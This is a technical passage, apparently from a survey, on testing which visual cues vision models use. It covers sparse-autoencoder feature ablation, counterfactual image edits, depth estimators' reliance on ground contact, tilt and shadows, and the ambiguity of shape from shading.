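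A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites the activations of one layer as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. It needs no class labels. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, train one on the activation vectors **x** of individual image patches. It computes

**f** = ReLU(*W*ₑ(**x** − **b**) + **c**) and **x̂** = *W*_d **f** + **b**,

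where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, **f** holds the feature strengths, and **x̂** is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the matrices *W*ₑ and *W*_d and the vectors **b** and **c** to minimise

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + *λ* Σₖ *f*ₖ.

The first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises active features, so a larger *λ* makes fewer of them active. The researchers name a feature by looking at the patches that activate it most. One of the 24,576 features they found in CLIP responds to car accidents, plane crashes, cartoons of crashes and damaged metal.

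To switch off feature *k*, they set *f*ₖ to zero, reconstruct the activations, and add back the original reconstruction error **x** − **x̂**. The result is **x** − *f*ₖ**d**ₖ, where **d**ₖ is the feature's direction, and the rest of the network runs on this altered vector. If they didn't add back the error, the output would also change because the autoencoder's reconstruction is imperfect. Stevens and colleagues report that, in a network that labels each part of a scene, they could suppress "sand" or "grass" while preserving the other labels.

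*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a larger survey in which people labelled about 6,600 features from all the layers of three kinds of transformer. When one transformer processed a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the most important features in the early layers responded to green. Features for roundness appeared by layer 6, and one specific to Granny Smiths appeared in layer 9. A heatmap would mark the apple for all of these features, whereas the features themselves separate its colour from its shape, if people have named them correctly.

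The researchers also switched off one feature in each of seven ImageNet classes. For freight cars, they traced the "freight car" feature back to features for graffiti, containers and wheels, then switched off graffiti. Across the seven classes, mean AUC on the test with cue-only photographs rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ordinary accuracy hardly changed, from 84.9% to 84.8%. The features clearly affected the output, but the researchers knew what to look for because Neuhaus and colleagues had already reported the cues in these classes. They also didn't switch off an unrelated feature of similar strength as a control. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) likewise starts from a known cue, because it selects features that are more active in pictures labelled as containing that cue.

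Another difficulty is that autoencoders trained on the same layer from different random starting points find different features. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, paired each feature with its closest counterpart in another autoencoder and switched off each in turn. If **δ** is the change in the network's output from switching off the original feature and **δ**′ the change from switching off its counterpart, the error is

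*ε* = Σ‖**δ**′ − **δ**‖² / Σ‖**δ**‖²,

summed over a set of images. A pair passed if *ε* was at most 0.25. A counterpart whose effect had the right direction but only half the size would just pass.

| Layer tested | Pairs that passed, of 2,560 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 1,790 | 70% |

When Li shuffled the counterparts, none of 4,608 pairs passed, so the matches are far better than chance. Still, most features at two of the three layers had no counterpart with the same effect. Letting up to eight features stand in for one, in case the second autoencoder had split a feature into several parts, added at most five passes per layer. These autoencoders were trained on only 4,000 photographs each, and the features of larger ones may match more often. Until someone shows that they do, a cue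 found with one autoencoder needs checking with another. Li also predicted the result correctly for about 99% of pairs by comparing what the two features add to the layer, which takes less compute because it doesn't require running the rest of the network.

### Letting a generator make the edit

Researchers can test candidate cues by using an image generator to change one attribute of a photograph at a time. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) uses a text-to-image model to edit attributes of faces, such as makeup or a fringe, and records how the scores of age and gender classifiers change. After the researchers added 100 edited faces to the training data, the age classifier's accuracy rose from 68% to 96% in the test for fringes, and the gender classifier's rose from 91% to 95% in the test for makeup. This suggests that a fringe had misled the age classifier. However, a classifier trained on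 edited faces may simply have got used to the generator's style, so the results that matter here are those on unedited photographs.

This approach still needs a list of attributes. Without one, a researcher can use the classifier's scores to guide the edit. For example, the procedure can start with a photograph of a cow and make small changes that raise the score for "camel", while a diffusion model keeps the picture realistic. If the researcher then sees that the grass has turned to sand but the animal is almost the same, the background is a strong candidate for a cue the classifier relies on.

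The usual failure is that several attributes change together, as with objects edited into new backgrounds. Adding a fringe also hides lines on the forehead, so an age classifier may be responding to the missing lines. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) reduces such side effects by penalizing changes to incidental factors that predict the label. This gives a cleaner edit of the object, but it would hinder a search for shortcuts, because the grass under the cow would tend to stay green even if the classifier depended on it.

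### What people notice when they don't know the cue

The discoveries described so far don't show how many cues the methods miss, so Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted cues themselves in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class. They then added the cue to pictures that a model had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the class with the planted cue. They classified a model as relying on the cue if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue.

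For each X-ray or photograph with a tag, researchers compared the model's heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the tag. The similarity score is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. Across four ways of making heatmaps, models that relied on the tag scored 0.65 to 0.81 on the hand X-rays. But normal models scored 0.46 to 0.61 on the same images, so their heatmaps also highlighted a tag they didn't use. In the dog photographs, the simplest kind of heatmap matched the tag slightly better for the normal model (0.76) than for the one that relied on it (0.71). None of the heatmaps reliably revealed reliance on the blurred background. Even a heatmap that marked the right region would not show whether the blur or the objects there had caused the prediction.

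The researchers also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They told only one group about possible misleading cues. Some participants saw heatmaps, others saw the training pictures that most influenced a prediction, and others saw scores from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user chose in advance. A control group saw only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

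| What participants saw | Not told: normal model | Not told: model relying on cue | Told: normal model | Told: model relying on cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method led uninformed participants to reject the faulty model, and that only TCAV led informed participants to do so. Their figures are slightly more favorable to explanations. Among uninformed participants, heatmaps and TCAV scores each lowered the median rating of the faulty model by one point, while predictions alone made no difference. A rating of 3 suggests doubt, but it wouldn't keep a faulty model out of use.

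*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some explanations may be effective when the cue is unknown. It proposes a score for comparing explanations of any kind in that setting. Such a score can show that an explanation contains evidence of a cue, but not that a person who isn't looking for the cue will notice it.

Clustering and class components avoid one of the problems in Adebayo's study. Clustering went through every test picture of a class, and the component method every training picture, so any pictures that contained the cue were among those examined, whereas a person looking at a few heatmaps may never see one. Both methods also found cues, such as the blue margins and bird feeders, without anyone naming them first. But neither study counted the cues it missed. The tests of sparse autoencoders don't show how many unknown cues would be missed either,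 since the researchers already knew the cues. A convincing answer to Adebayo and colleagues would be a blinded trial in which one team plants cues, including some as inconspicuous as blur, and another team uses the newer methods to find them.

### From candidate to confirmed cue

Suppose a search finds a feature that is active in many pictures of freight cars, and the pictures that activate it most contain graffiti. The investigator writes down a name for the feature that is specific enough to test, such as "painted lettering on any surface". A second person, who has seen only the name, then predicts which pictures in a new set will activate the feature. The set should include near misses, such as printed signs and brightly coloured walls without lettering. If signs activate the feature just as strongly, the name is too narrow.

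The investigator then paints over the graffiti in pictures of freight cars and adds graffiti to pictures of other things. Any edit can disturb a network, so each one needs a control of equal size. The control for painting over graffiti is to paint over the same area of plain metal on the same car, changing the pixels by about the same amount. The control for switching off a feature is to switch off another feature with an equally large contribution to the layer, ideally on the same patches. If every direction **d**ₖ is scaled to length 1, the size of a contribution is *f*ₖ, so the investigator can match the sum of *f*ₖ² over the test pictures. Several controls are better than one, since a single control feature may happen to matter for the class.

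The results for the painted pictures might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Edit | Change in "freight car" probability, first pictures | Change, fresh pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Paint over graffiti | −30 points | −24 points |
| Paint over equal area of plain metal | −9 points | −8 points |
| Difference | −21 points | −16 points |

Without the control, the investigator would attribute the full 30 points to graffiti. The effect shrinks on fresh pictures because the search picked this candidate partly for its unusually large effect on the first ones. Fresh pictures also remove most false alarms. If 1,000 candidates have no real effect and each has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck, about 50 will pass, and only two or three will pass again on new pictures. If the candidate came from a sparse autoencoder, the investigator should also repeat the test with an autoencoder trained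 from a different starting point.

Editing the picture and switching off the feature can give different results. If switching off the feature lowers the "freight car" score but painting over graffiti doesn't, the feature matters but is probably mislabeled. If painting over graffiti lowers the score but switching off the feature doesn't, the network probably detects graffiti through other features as well, and the investigator should keep looking for them.

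## Testing how a model judges distance in a single image

Editing one property of a picture at a time can also show how a depth estimator judges an object's distance. Either a car's apparent size or the point in the image where its wheels meet the road is enough to work out its distance in metres. An experimenter can change one cue without the other and see which one the estimate depends on.

### Two routes to a distance

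In a simple camera, light from the scene passes through a single point and lands on a flat image. By similar triangles, an object of height *H* at distance *Z* covers *h* = *fH*/*Z* pixels from top to bottom, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. Rearranged, this gives

*Z* = *fH* / *h*.

A model that judges distance this way must recognise the object and know its usual size. The object can be anywhere in the picture, even in the air.

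The other route uses the point where the object touches the ground. If the camera is at height *Y* above flat ground, that point is *Y* below the camera and *Z* in front of it. It therefore appears *y* = *fY*/*Z* pixels below the horizon, and

*Z* = *fY* / *y*.

This works for any object that stands on the ground, even if the training data contained nothing like it. But the model needs the camera's height and the position of the horizon, and the ground must be flat.

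For a camera on a car, *f* might be 720 pixels and *Y* 1.65 m. If the wheels of the car ahead touch the road 40 pixels below the horizon, the distance is 720 × 1.65 / 40 = 29.7 m. If the camera then tilts up by 1°, everything in the picture, including the horizon, moves down by about 720 × tan 1° = 12.6 pixels. A model that finds the new horizon still measures 40 pixels, but one that assumes a fixed horizon measures 52.6 and puts the car at 22.6 m, which is 24% too close. For a car 9.9 m away, the same tilt causes an error of only about 10%. A downward tilt of 1° causes a larger error than an upward one, because the measured *y* shrinks to 27.4 pixels and the estimate for the car at 29.7 m rises to 43.3 m.

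A model that estimates distance from an object's size is unaffected by tilt, but it will get the distance wrong if it misjudges what the object is. If it mistakes a van 2 m high for a car 1.5 m high, it will place the van at three-quarters of its true distance, an error about as large as the one from the upward tilt.

### Moving and resizing cars

Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, tested which route four CNNs followed. All four came from earlier studies and were trained on KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes filmed from a car. MonoDepth was trained on pairs of images taken side by side, SfMLearner and LKVOLearner on video, and Semodepth partly on measured distances.

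The researchers cut cars and a few other objects out of KITTI pictures and pasted them into others where the same position was free, such as an empty lane to the left. They then simulated distances from one to three times the original, in steps of 0.1. For a car at *k* times its original distance, both its height in the picture and its distance below the horizon should shrink to 1/*k* of their original values. One set of pictures changed both, a second changed only the position, and a third changed only the size. For a car 1.5 m high in the example above, doubling the distance gives these predictions:

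| Pasted car | Ground contact below horizon | Height in picture | Distance from ground contact | Distance from size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 pixels | 36.4 pixels | 30 m | 30 m |
| Position and size changed | 20 pixels | 18.2 pixels | 59 m | 59 m |
| Position only | 20 pixels | 36.4 pixels | 59 m | 30 m |
| Size only | 40 pixels | 18.2 pixels | 30 m | 59 m |

The researchers averaged each network's estimate over a flat part of the car's front or rear, so that the car's apparent length would not affect the result. When both position and size changed, three networks followed the simulated distance closely, while LKVOLearner overestimated it. When only the position changed, all four still roughly tracked the distance, though Semodepth underestimated it and the others overestimated it. When only the size changed, none of the networks' distance estimates changed.

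In the terms used for shape and texture, this is a test of cue preference, and the preference for position was almost complete. The networks may still have learned something about size, since MonoDepth's estimates varied more when position changed without size, so a car of the wrong size did affect them somewhat. The networks' answer to the size-only pictures isn't strictly a mistake either. Dividing the two formulas gives *h*/*y* = *H*/*Y*, so a car that shrinks while its wheels stay in place could be a half-size car at the same distance. But half-size cars are rare on real roads, and a network that gave weight to familiar size would have estimated that the car was at least a little farther away.

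Pasted cars may also fail to match the light and shadows around them. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) avoids this by rendering whole scenes in which object size, vertical position and true depth can vary separately. Perspective can make an object look larger or higher than expected from its settings, so the researchers measure size and vertical position in the rendered image and adjust the scene until the cues conflict as intended. They also look for natural photographs with the same conflicts, using a depth sensor to determine which object is closer.

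### Tilting the camera

Estimating distance from where an object touches the ground requires the horizon's position in the image. Van Dijk and de Croon therefore tested whether the networks found this position in each image or used a fixed one. On flat ground, 1/*Z* = *y*/(*fY*), so inverse distance is zero at the horizon and increases linearly below it. The researchers fitted a line to the road in MonoDepth's depth maps, extended it to zero to find the horizon the maps implied, and compared that with the true horizon from a laser scanner. In ordinary KITTI images, the implied horizon moved only 0.60 pixels for each pixel the true horizon moved.

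That figure could be too low, because the true horizon varied by only about 10 pixels either way and any errors in the laser data would flatten the slope. Van Dijk and de Croon therefore imitated tilt by cropping pictures up to 30 pixels above or below the centre, equivalent to about 2–3°. All four networks again underestimated the shift. In an earlier version of the paper, they give the slope for MonoDepth as 0.71. If a network corrected the positions of cars to the same extent, a 1° upward tilt would leave 3.6 of the 12.6 pixels uncorrected, and the car at 29.7 m would appear to be at 27.2 m. This is much better than the 22.6 m with no correction, but it is still an 8% error from a tilt that a bump or a heavy load could produce.

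The slopes describe the road surface, so the researchers also measured the distance estimates for cars and other obstacles directly. These estimates also changed with the crop, although cropping doesn't change how far an object is from the horizon in the image. The networks must therefore have relied partly on the object's position in the frame. They also underestimated sideways tilt, which the researchers simulated by rotating the crop by up to 10°.

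### Shadows and the edge at the ground

A network has to detect an object before it can use the point where the object touches the ground to judge distance. When Van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge and a dog onto the road, MonoDepth's depth map showed flat road in their place. Unfamiliarity doesn't fully explain this failure, since the network did detect other pasted shapes that looked nothing like cars, and its distance estimates for them varied with the position of their lowest points.

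The researchers then removed parts of a car to see what detection required. Without its interior, the car still appeared almost whole in the depth map, so the outline seemed to be enough. Without its bottom edge, only the two sides appeared, as separate thin objects. They next varied the brightness and thickness of the bottom edge over 60 backgrounds. A completely black edge at least 13 pixels thick kept the average distance error below 10%, measured against the estimate for a realistic object. A white edge did not work, even though it contrasted with the road about as strongly, so the network needed the edge to be dark.

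Cars in KITTI almost always have a dark shadow underneath. When the researchers added a black shadow below the fridge and the dog, MonoDepth detected both, although it detected the fridge only as far as the gap between its doors. Relying on the shadow is therefore a shortcut that can fail when the network has to detect pale objects in flat light, or anything else without a dark base. The researchers made only a few of these edits and tested them only on MonoDepth. They don't establish why the networks behave as they do, but they suggest too little variation in the training pictures and the design of CNNs as possible causes. CNNs respond to a pattern in much the same way wherever it appears in an image, but not when its size changes.

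### Newer depth estimators

Current depth estimators are trained on far more varied pictures than KITTI's, so they may handle tilt and size differently. The pasting test is easy to repeat because it needs only a picture and a depth map. *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?* reran it on DPT, a transformer, but DPT also predates the estimators now in use.

Nugent, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested nine more recent models, including Depth Anything V2 and Depth Pro, in *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations*. They used a program to generate three-dimensional scenes that none of the models had trained on, then changed one aspect of each scene at a time. The object of interest in each scene was a chair, desk, cabinet, fish or cactus. The figures below show how much a model's error on that object varied between versions of a scene,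 so a lower figure means steadier accuracy.

| Change | Average of nine models | Depth Anything V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zooming while moving the camera to keep the object's size | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Tilting the camera sideways | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| New materials on every object | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Turning the camera left, right, up or down | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| New material on the object of interest | 0.31 | 0.24 |
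| Moving the object | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Different lighting | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Enlarging the object while keeping its outline in the picture | 0.18 | 0.13 |

Camera changes affected the models most, while lighting changes and enlarging the object affected them least. This order depends partly on how large the researchers made each change, since tilt and light strength have no common unit.

These results don't show whether newer models still use ground contact. Before calculating the error, Nugent and colleagues rescaled and shifted each estimate to fit the true depth of the object as closely as possible. A model that put every part of a chair at three-quarters of its true distance would therefore have no error. The scores measure how well a model recovers the relative depth of the object's parts, while van Dijk and de Croon measured how far away a model placed the whole object. For the same reason,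 the good score for enlarged objects doesn't show whether models use familiar size. Researchers still need to paste or render cars as in the earlier study and record a current model's estimates without fitting them to each object.

### Brightness, colour and texture

Brightness can indicate depth in two ways. When light comes from one direction, a surface's brightness depends on its orientation, so shading is a cue to 3D shape. Under diffuse light, as on a cloudy day, a point's brightness depends on how much of the sky it is exposed to. Hollows receive less light than the surface around them, so within a small region, darker points tend to be farther away. In *Luminance contrast provides metric depth information*, Hibbard, Goutcher and colleagues (2023) tested whether people use this relation. They arranged 3D scans of natural objects into cluttered scenes and changed only the brightness.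 Making the near parts of each object lighter and its far parts darker affected how much depth people saw in the object, but making whole objects lighter or darker according to their distance did not affect how far away they seemed.

This makes sense because a dark object may be made of dark material. In a second experiment, the researchers showed people dot patterns that differed slightly between the two eyes. Stronger brightness contrast increased the perceived depth only when it agreed with the difference between the eyes' views. People therefore seem to treat brightness as evidence of depth only where a change of material is unlikely to explain it.

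Lau, Dasmahapatra and Kim directly tested the effect of brightness on a fairly recent depth estimator, the first version of Depth Anything, in *Feature Contribution in Monocular Depth Estimation*, though they did not test the kind of change that affected people. They used a segmentation model to divide each picture into objects, then randomised one property of each object separately. They changed its overall brightness, hue (the kind of colour) or saturation (the purity of the colour), or scrambled its texture while keeping its outline. They used KITTI for outdoor scenes and NYU Depth V2 (NYUv2), a collection of indoor pictures with measured distances. The table shows the share of pixels for which the estimate was within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance.

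| Property randomised | KITTI | NYUv2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 97.1% |
| Hue | 94.9% | 97.0% |
| Saturation | 94.5% | 96.5% |
| Brightness | 82.5% | 92.7% |
| Texture | 81.1% | 87.5% |

Colour hardly affected accuracy, whereas random brightness lowered it by 13 points outdoors and 4.5 indoors. Van Dijk and de Croon had found a similar pattern in MonoDepth. By the same measure, its accuracy fell only from 84.1% to 83.1% on grey images and to 81.6% on images with false colours but the original brightness. It fell to 71.4% or lower when every object was a single flat colour, which removed texture and variations in brightness.

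Lau and colleagues observed that Depth Anything often turned a sudden change in brightness into a sudden change in depth. This explains the loss without assuming that the model treats dark surfaces as nearer or farther. The segmentation model may split a wall or road into several pieces, and giving each piece a random brightness creates edges where the real surface is continuous. As with the seams in shuffled photographs, a useful control would add equally strong edges without changing each piece's average brightness.

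The loss from scrambling texture is also hard to attribute to a single cue. After the researchers scrambled a road, the model assigned one depth to all of it. One would expect this if the model used the texture gradient, but scrambling also removes lane markings, gradual shading and the edges of small parts, any of which the model could have used to judge that the road recedes.

*Plausible Is Not Proven* (Ali, Rayyan and colleagues, 2026) tested an edit more closely related to lighting. The researchers brightened poorly lit regions where a small version of Depth Anything V2 had made errors, along with control regions of similar area, distance and initial error. If darkness had caused the errors, brightening should have reduced them more in the dark regions than in the controls. The study tested four supposed causes of error with edits of this kind. Only one edit supported the stated cause,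 and the researchers describe that result as exploratory, so the study offers at best weak evidence that poor lighting caused the errors. No published test appears to have changed the relation between brightness and depth within objects, as Hibbard and colleagues did in testing people, and measured how a current depth estimator responds.

Training a separate network on each cue instead measures how much information about depth the cue carries. Wu, Heng and colleagues (2023) did this in *Depth Insight*, using indoor pictures from NYUv2. They trained the same kind of CNN on each version of the pictures and measured accuracy as before.

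| Training and test pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original colour pictures | 98.1% |
| Edges only | 96.5% |
| Shuffled patches, to keep local texture | 50.0% |
| Scrambled colour pictures | 43.5% |
| Scrambled saturation | 36.9% |
| Scrambled grey pictures | 36.1% |

Wu and colleagues call the edge pictures "shape", but they preserve nearly every geometric cue to distance, including ground contact, apparent size, occlusion and converging lines. The high score on these pictures shows that edges are enough to learn the task indoors, but not which of these cues the network used. The low scores are hard to interpret without a baseline, because a network that ignored its input and always predicted the average depth would also get some pixels right, possibly almost 36%. In the colour and saturation tests, the researchers scrambled the depth maps in the same way as the pictures, so those networks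 had less information and also had to predict a scrambled target.

### Probing for depth cues

DepthCues, the benchmark that probes 20 vision models, measures whether the information behind six pictorial cues is decodable from a model's features. Danier and colleagues gave each cue its own task:

| Cue | Task for the probe |
|---|---|
| Height in the image | Locate the horizon |
| Light and shadow | Decide whether a shadow belongs to an object |
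| Occlusion | Decide whether something partly hides an object |
| Perspective | Locate the main vanishing point |
| Size | Decide which of two objects is larger in reality |
| Texture gradient | Decide which of two regions on a textured plane is closer |

For tasks about objects or regions, the researchers averaged the frozen model's features over each one. If a task involved two, they subtracted one average from the other. A small two-layer network, called a probe, then predicted the answer from the result. The horizon and the vanishing point depend on the whole picture, so for those tasks the probe could combine features from all positions. The researchers tried several layers of each model, chose the best one on separate validation pictures, and trained the final probe five times from different starting points. They also tested probes that received only the objects' coordinates, to measure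 how much position alone could explain. The researchers themselves answered about 95% of a sample of the questions correctly.

Depth Anything V2 had the highest average score and CLIP the lowest. DINOv2 and Stable Diffusion were in the top five although neither had trained on measured depth, while MiDaS, an older depth estimator, scored below several models that had not trained on depth. No model did well on all six tasks. Models that scored well also tended to give better depth estimates when the researchers trained a simple probe for that purpose.

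The models ranked differently on texture gradient. The three trained on several views of the same scene or object (CroCo, LRM and DUSt3R) were all in the top four, with CroCo first. CroCo learns to fill in hidden parts of one view using another, which requires matching fine surface detail between the two. Danier and colleagues suggest that this is why it does well. This is plausible, but the models also differ in their training images, and texture gradient is the only one of the six tasks that uses computer-generated images.

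A good probe score doesn't show that the model uses the cue, and here it may not even show that the features contain the cue in a form suited to judging distance. A probe can learn that a car is larger than a pedestrian by recognising both, without comparing their sizes in the picture or working out how far away they are. The researchers used two-layer probes because these outperformed simpler ones, so some answers may also depend on calculations that the probe performs but the model's own later layers never do.

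A probe might locate the horizon in a depth estimator's features after any tilt, even if the layers that produce the depth map don't use that information. The estimator would then do perfectly on the probe test but still place the car at 22.6 m when the camera tilts up by 1°. An experimenter could remove the horizon information from the features, with the same kind of control as for switching off a feature, but tilting the camera and recording the estimated distances is simpler and tests the output directly.

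Danier and colleagues also tried to teach DINOv2 the cues by training it further on all six tasks. They then froze it again and measured how well a simple probe could estimate depth from its features on two datasets, NYUv2 and DIW. The error on DIW is how often the estimated depth order of two points disagrees with people's labels.

| Features given to the depth probe | Accuracy on NYUv2 | Disagreement on DIW |
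|---|---|---|
| Original DINOv2 | 87.78% | 11.99% |
| DINOv2 trained on DepthCues | 87.06% | 11.95% |
| Original DINOv2 and random noise | 87.56% | 12.20% |
| Original and trained DINOv2 together | 88.46% | 11.72% |

The rise from 87.78% to 88.46% therefore required both sets of features. The trained model alone did slightly worse than the original on NYUv2, perhaps because the DepthCues pictures are too few and too similar. Adding noise didn't help, so the gain doesn't come only from giving the probe more numbers. It could come from combining two slightly different copies of DINOv2, whatever the second one had learned. Training the second copy on an unrelated task would test that. NYUv2 also shares some pictures with the size task, so the small improvement on DIW is better evidence. Either way, the experiment shows that features shaped by these tasks can help a new probe estimate depth,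 but not which cues the original features contributed.

### Comparing errors with people's

People also make systematic errors when they judge distance in photographs, and a model that makes the same errors might be using similar cues. In *Human-like monocular depth biases in deep neural networks*, Kubota and Fukiage (2025) collected distance estimates in metres from 898 people for eight points in each of 654 NYUv2 pictures, and kept the answers of 742 people. Each point had about 19 usable answers.

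Distant points seemed too close and near points too far away. The researchers fitted the curve

estimate = 2.37 × (true distance)^0.543 − 0.808,

which turns 2 m into about 2.6 m, 4 m into 4.2 m, and 8 m into 6.5 m. People also judged points lower in the picture to be closer than they really were.

To find out how far people shared the same errors, the researchers repeatedly split the participants into two halves and compared the average answers of each half. The correlation between halves was 0.895, but two groups will agree to some extent just because both are partly right. Partial correlation removes that part. Each half had a correlation of about 0.674 with the true distances, so the correlation between their errors is

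(0.895 − 0.674²) / (1 − 0.674²) = 0.81.

Different people make very similar errors, so their errors can be reliably compared with those of networks. Of the 64 networks in the study, the more accurate ones resembled people more closely in several respects, including how they stretched or tilted the depth of a whole scene.

*Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Human-Likeness* (Kubota and Fukiage, 2025), a larger study by the same researchers, complicates this result. They collected new human judgements at 16 points per picture for both NYUv2 and KITTI, and compared them with 69 models. They rescaled and shifted the estimates for each picture to fit the true distances, then measured how closely the remaining errors of models and people matched. On both datasets, the most human-like models had intermediate accuracy, while the most accurate ones made errors similar to one another's but different from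 people's. A model's similarity to people on one dataset was only weakly correlated with its similarity on the other (*r* = 0.28). The two studies measure similarity differently, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the second gives no reason to expect more accurate models to judge depth more as people do.

Models in the larger study tended to judge lower points as closer, though less consistently than people did. This bias could be a sign of the ground-contact route, but a model could also acquire it by learning the average layout of a room, without locating the horizon or any point of contact, because the lower part of an indoor picture usually shows nearby floor. Shared errors are therefore weak evidence of shared cues, and Kubota and Fukiage point out that a model may make human-like errors while relying on different cues.

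Changing a cue and showing the result to both people and models is a better comparison. Van Dijk and de Croon cite an experiment in which people judged the distance of cubes of various sizes. Apparent size influenced their answers even though they didn't know how large the cubes were and could see how high each one stood in the field of view. People would therefore probably judge a pasted car to be farther away if it were shrunk, whereas shrinking it didn't change the distance estimated by any of the four networks.

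## Testing how a model infers the solid shape of an object

A depth estimator can place a car at the right distance without estimating how its bonnet curves. To infer an object's solid shape, a model needs cues that vary across a single surface, and the most direct is shading. But many shapes can produce the same shading, so the model also has to use other cues, or what it learned in training about typical shapes and lighting.

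### Why brightness is ambiguous

A matt surface scatters light evenly, so it looks equally bright from every side. The brightness of a point on it is

*I* = *ρL* cos *θ*,

where *ρ*, the reflectance, is the share of light that the surface reflects, *L* is the strength of the light, and *θ* is the angle between the light and the surface normal (the direction perpendicular to the surface).

Suppose that *L* is 1. White plaster with a reflectance of 0.8, tilted 60° away from the light, has a brightness of 0.8 × cos 60° = 0.4. Grey paint with a reflectance of 0.4, facing the light directly, has a brightness of 0.4 × cos 0° = 0.4. A camera records the same value for both. Even given that the surface is plaster, a model could infer only that it is tilted 60° from the light, not in which direction.

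Painters use this ambiguity to make flat walls look three-dimensional. Yu and Smith (2021), in *Outdoor inverse rendering from a single image using multiview self-supervision*, trained a network to split outdoor photographs into reflectance, surface orientation, shadow and lighting. When they showed it walls with painted windows and doors, the network reconstructed the paintings as real relief.

Comparing neighbouring points narrows the possibilities but leaves at least two. Let *p* and *q* be the slopes of the surface in the horizontal and vertical directions, and let the light come from the direction (*a*, *b*, *c*), with *c* pointing towards the camera. For *L* = 1, the equation becomes

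*I* = *ρ*(*c* − *pa* − *qb*) / √(1 + *p*² + *q*²).

Reversing the signs of the slopes *p* and *q* turns a bump into a dent, and reversing *a* and *b* moves the light to the opposite side. Doing both leaves *I* unchanged, so a bump lit from above looks exactly like a dent lit from below. If the lighting and reflectance are both unknown, flattened and tilted versions of the surface can also produce the same picture.

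Real light is more complicated than the equation allows. *Qualitative shape from shading* describes simulations of 19 algorithms that all assumed uniform light across the visible surface. Shadows and reflected light break that assumption in almost every natural scene. When it was broken, the algorithms often produced ridges and valleys that weren't there.

### The assumption that light comes from above

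People usually see a disc that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom as a bump, and the same disc upside down as a dent, because they assume that the light comes from above. In *A prior for global convexity in local shape from shading*, Langer and Bülthoff (2000) list two other assumptions that people use, that they are looking from above and that the object bulges outwards overall. Morgenstern, Murray and Harris (2011) report in *The human visual system's assumption that light comes from above is weak* that even barely visible evidence of another light direction outweighs the assumption of overhead light.

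In 2019, van Dijk and de Croon found no work on whether depth networks share such assumptions. Yu and Smith later tried their network on a well-known photograph of plates that can look either raised or hollow. The network reconstructed every plate as raised when the picture was upright and as hollow when it was upside down, estimating light from above both times. When the picture was on its side, it reconstructed some plates as raised and others as hollow. The network had trained on outdoor photographs from the web, but its tendency to estimate light from above may instead come from a separate model of outdoor lighting that the researchers had given it.

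Han, Zickler and Nishino (2024), in *Multistable Shape from Shading Emerges from Patch Diffusion*, compared several networks on pictures designed to be ambiguous. Wonder3D and Marigold, which both build on Stable Diffusion, tended to produce the shape consistent with light from above. For two of the surfaces, that shape was a hollow, but Depth Anything, which was trained on a very large collection of photographs, produced a bump. It may be biased toward bulging shapes, though two surfaces are too few to establish that. Training on so many photographs evidently doesn't guarantee a bias toward lighting from above.

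Han and colleagues also trained a small network on about 8,000 rendered pictures of 400 objects. The light came from random directions, and the training set included reversed copies of surface patches. The network produced both the raised and the hollow version of ambiguous pictures. That fits the idea that networks learn to assume light from above from their training images, but this network also differed in design, as it was built to give several answers. A direct test would train two copies of one network on the same objects, lit from above for one copy and from random directions for the other, then show both the same ambiguous discs.

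### Seven models and one measure of error

An image-to-3D model takes a picture of an object and outputs its complete shape, including the back. In *Cue3D*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested which cues seven of these models rely on. OpenLRM and SF3D compute the shape in one pass. LGM, CRM and InstantMesh first generate pictures of the object from other sides, then combine them. Hunyuan3D-2 and Trellis generate the shape itself, much as a diffusion model generates a picture.

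The researchers used 412 scanned household objects and 500 toys that people had modelled on a computer. They left out trivial shapes such as boxes and rendered each object from a random viewpoint under realistic lighting. Because they controlled the renderer, they could remove shading or texture without the side effects that blurring a photograph would have.

They measured error by Chamfer distance. This takes *n* points *x*ᵢ on the model's surface and *m* points *y*ⱼ on the true one, and finds the distance *d* from each point to the nearest point on the other surface:

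error = (1/2*n*) Σᵢ *d*(*x*ᵢ) + (1/2*m*) Σⱼ *d*(*y*ⱼ).

Measuring distance in both directions helps show when a model has left out part of an object. If a model produced only one leg of a chair, every point on its output would be close to the real chair, but most points on the real chair would be far from the output.

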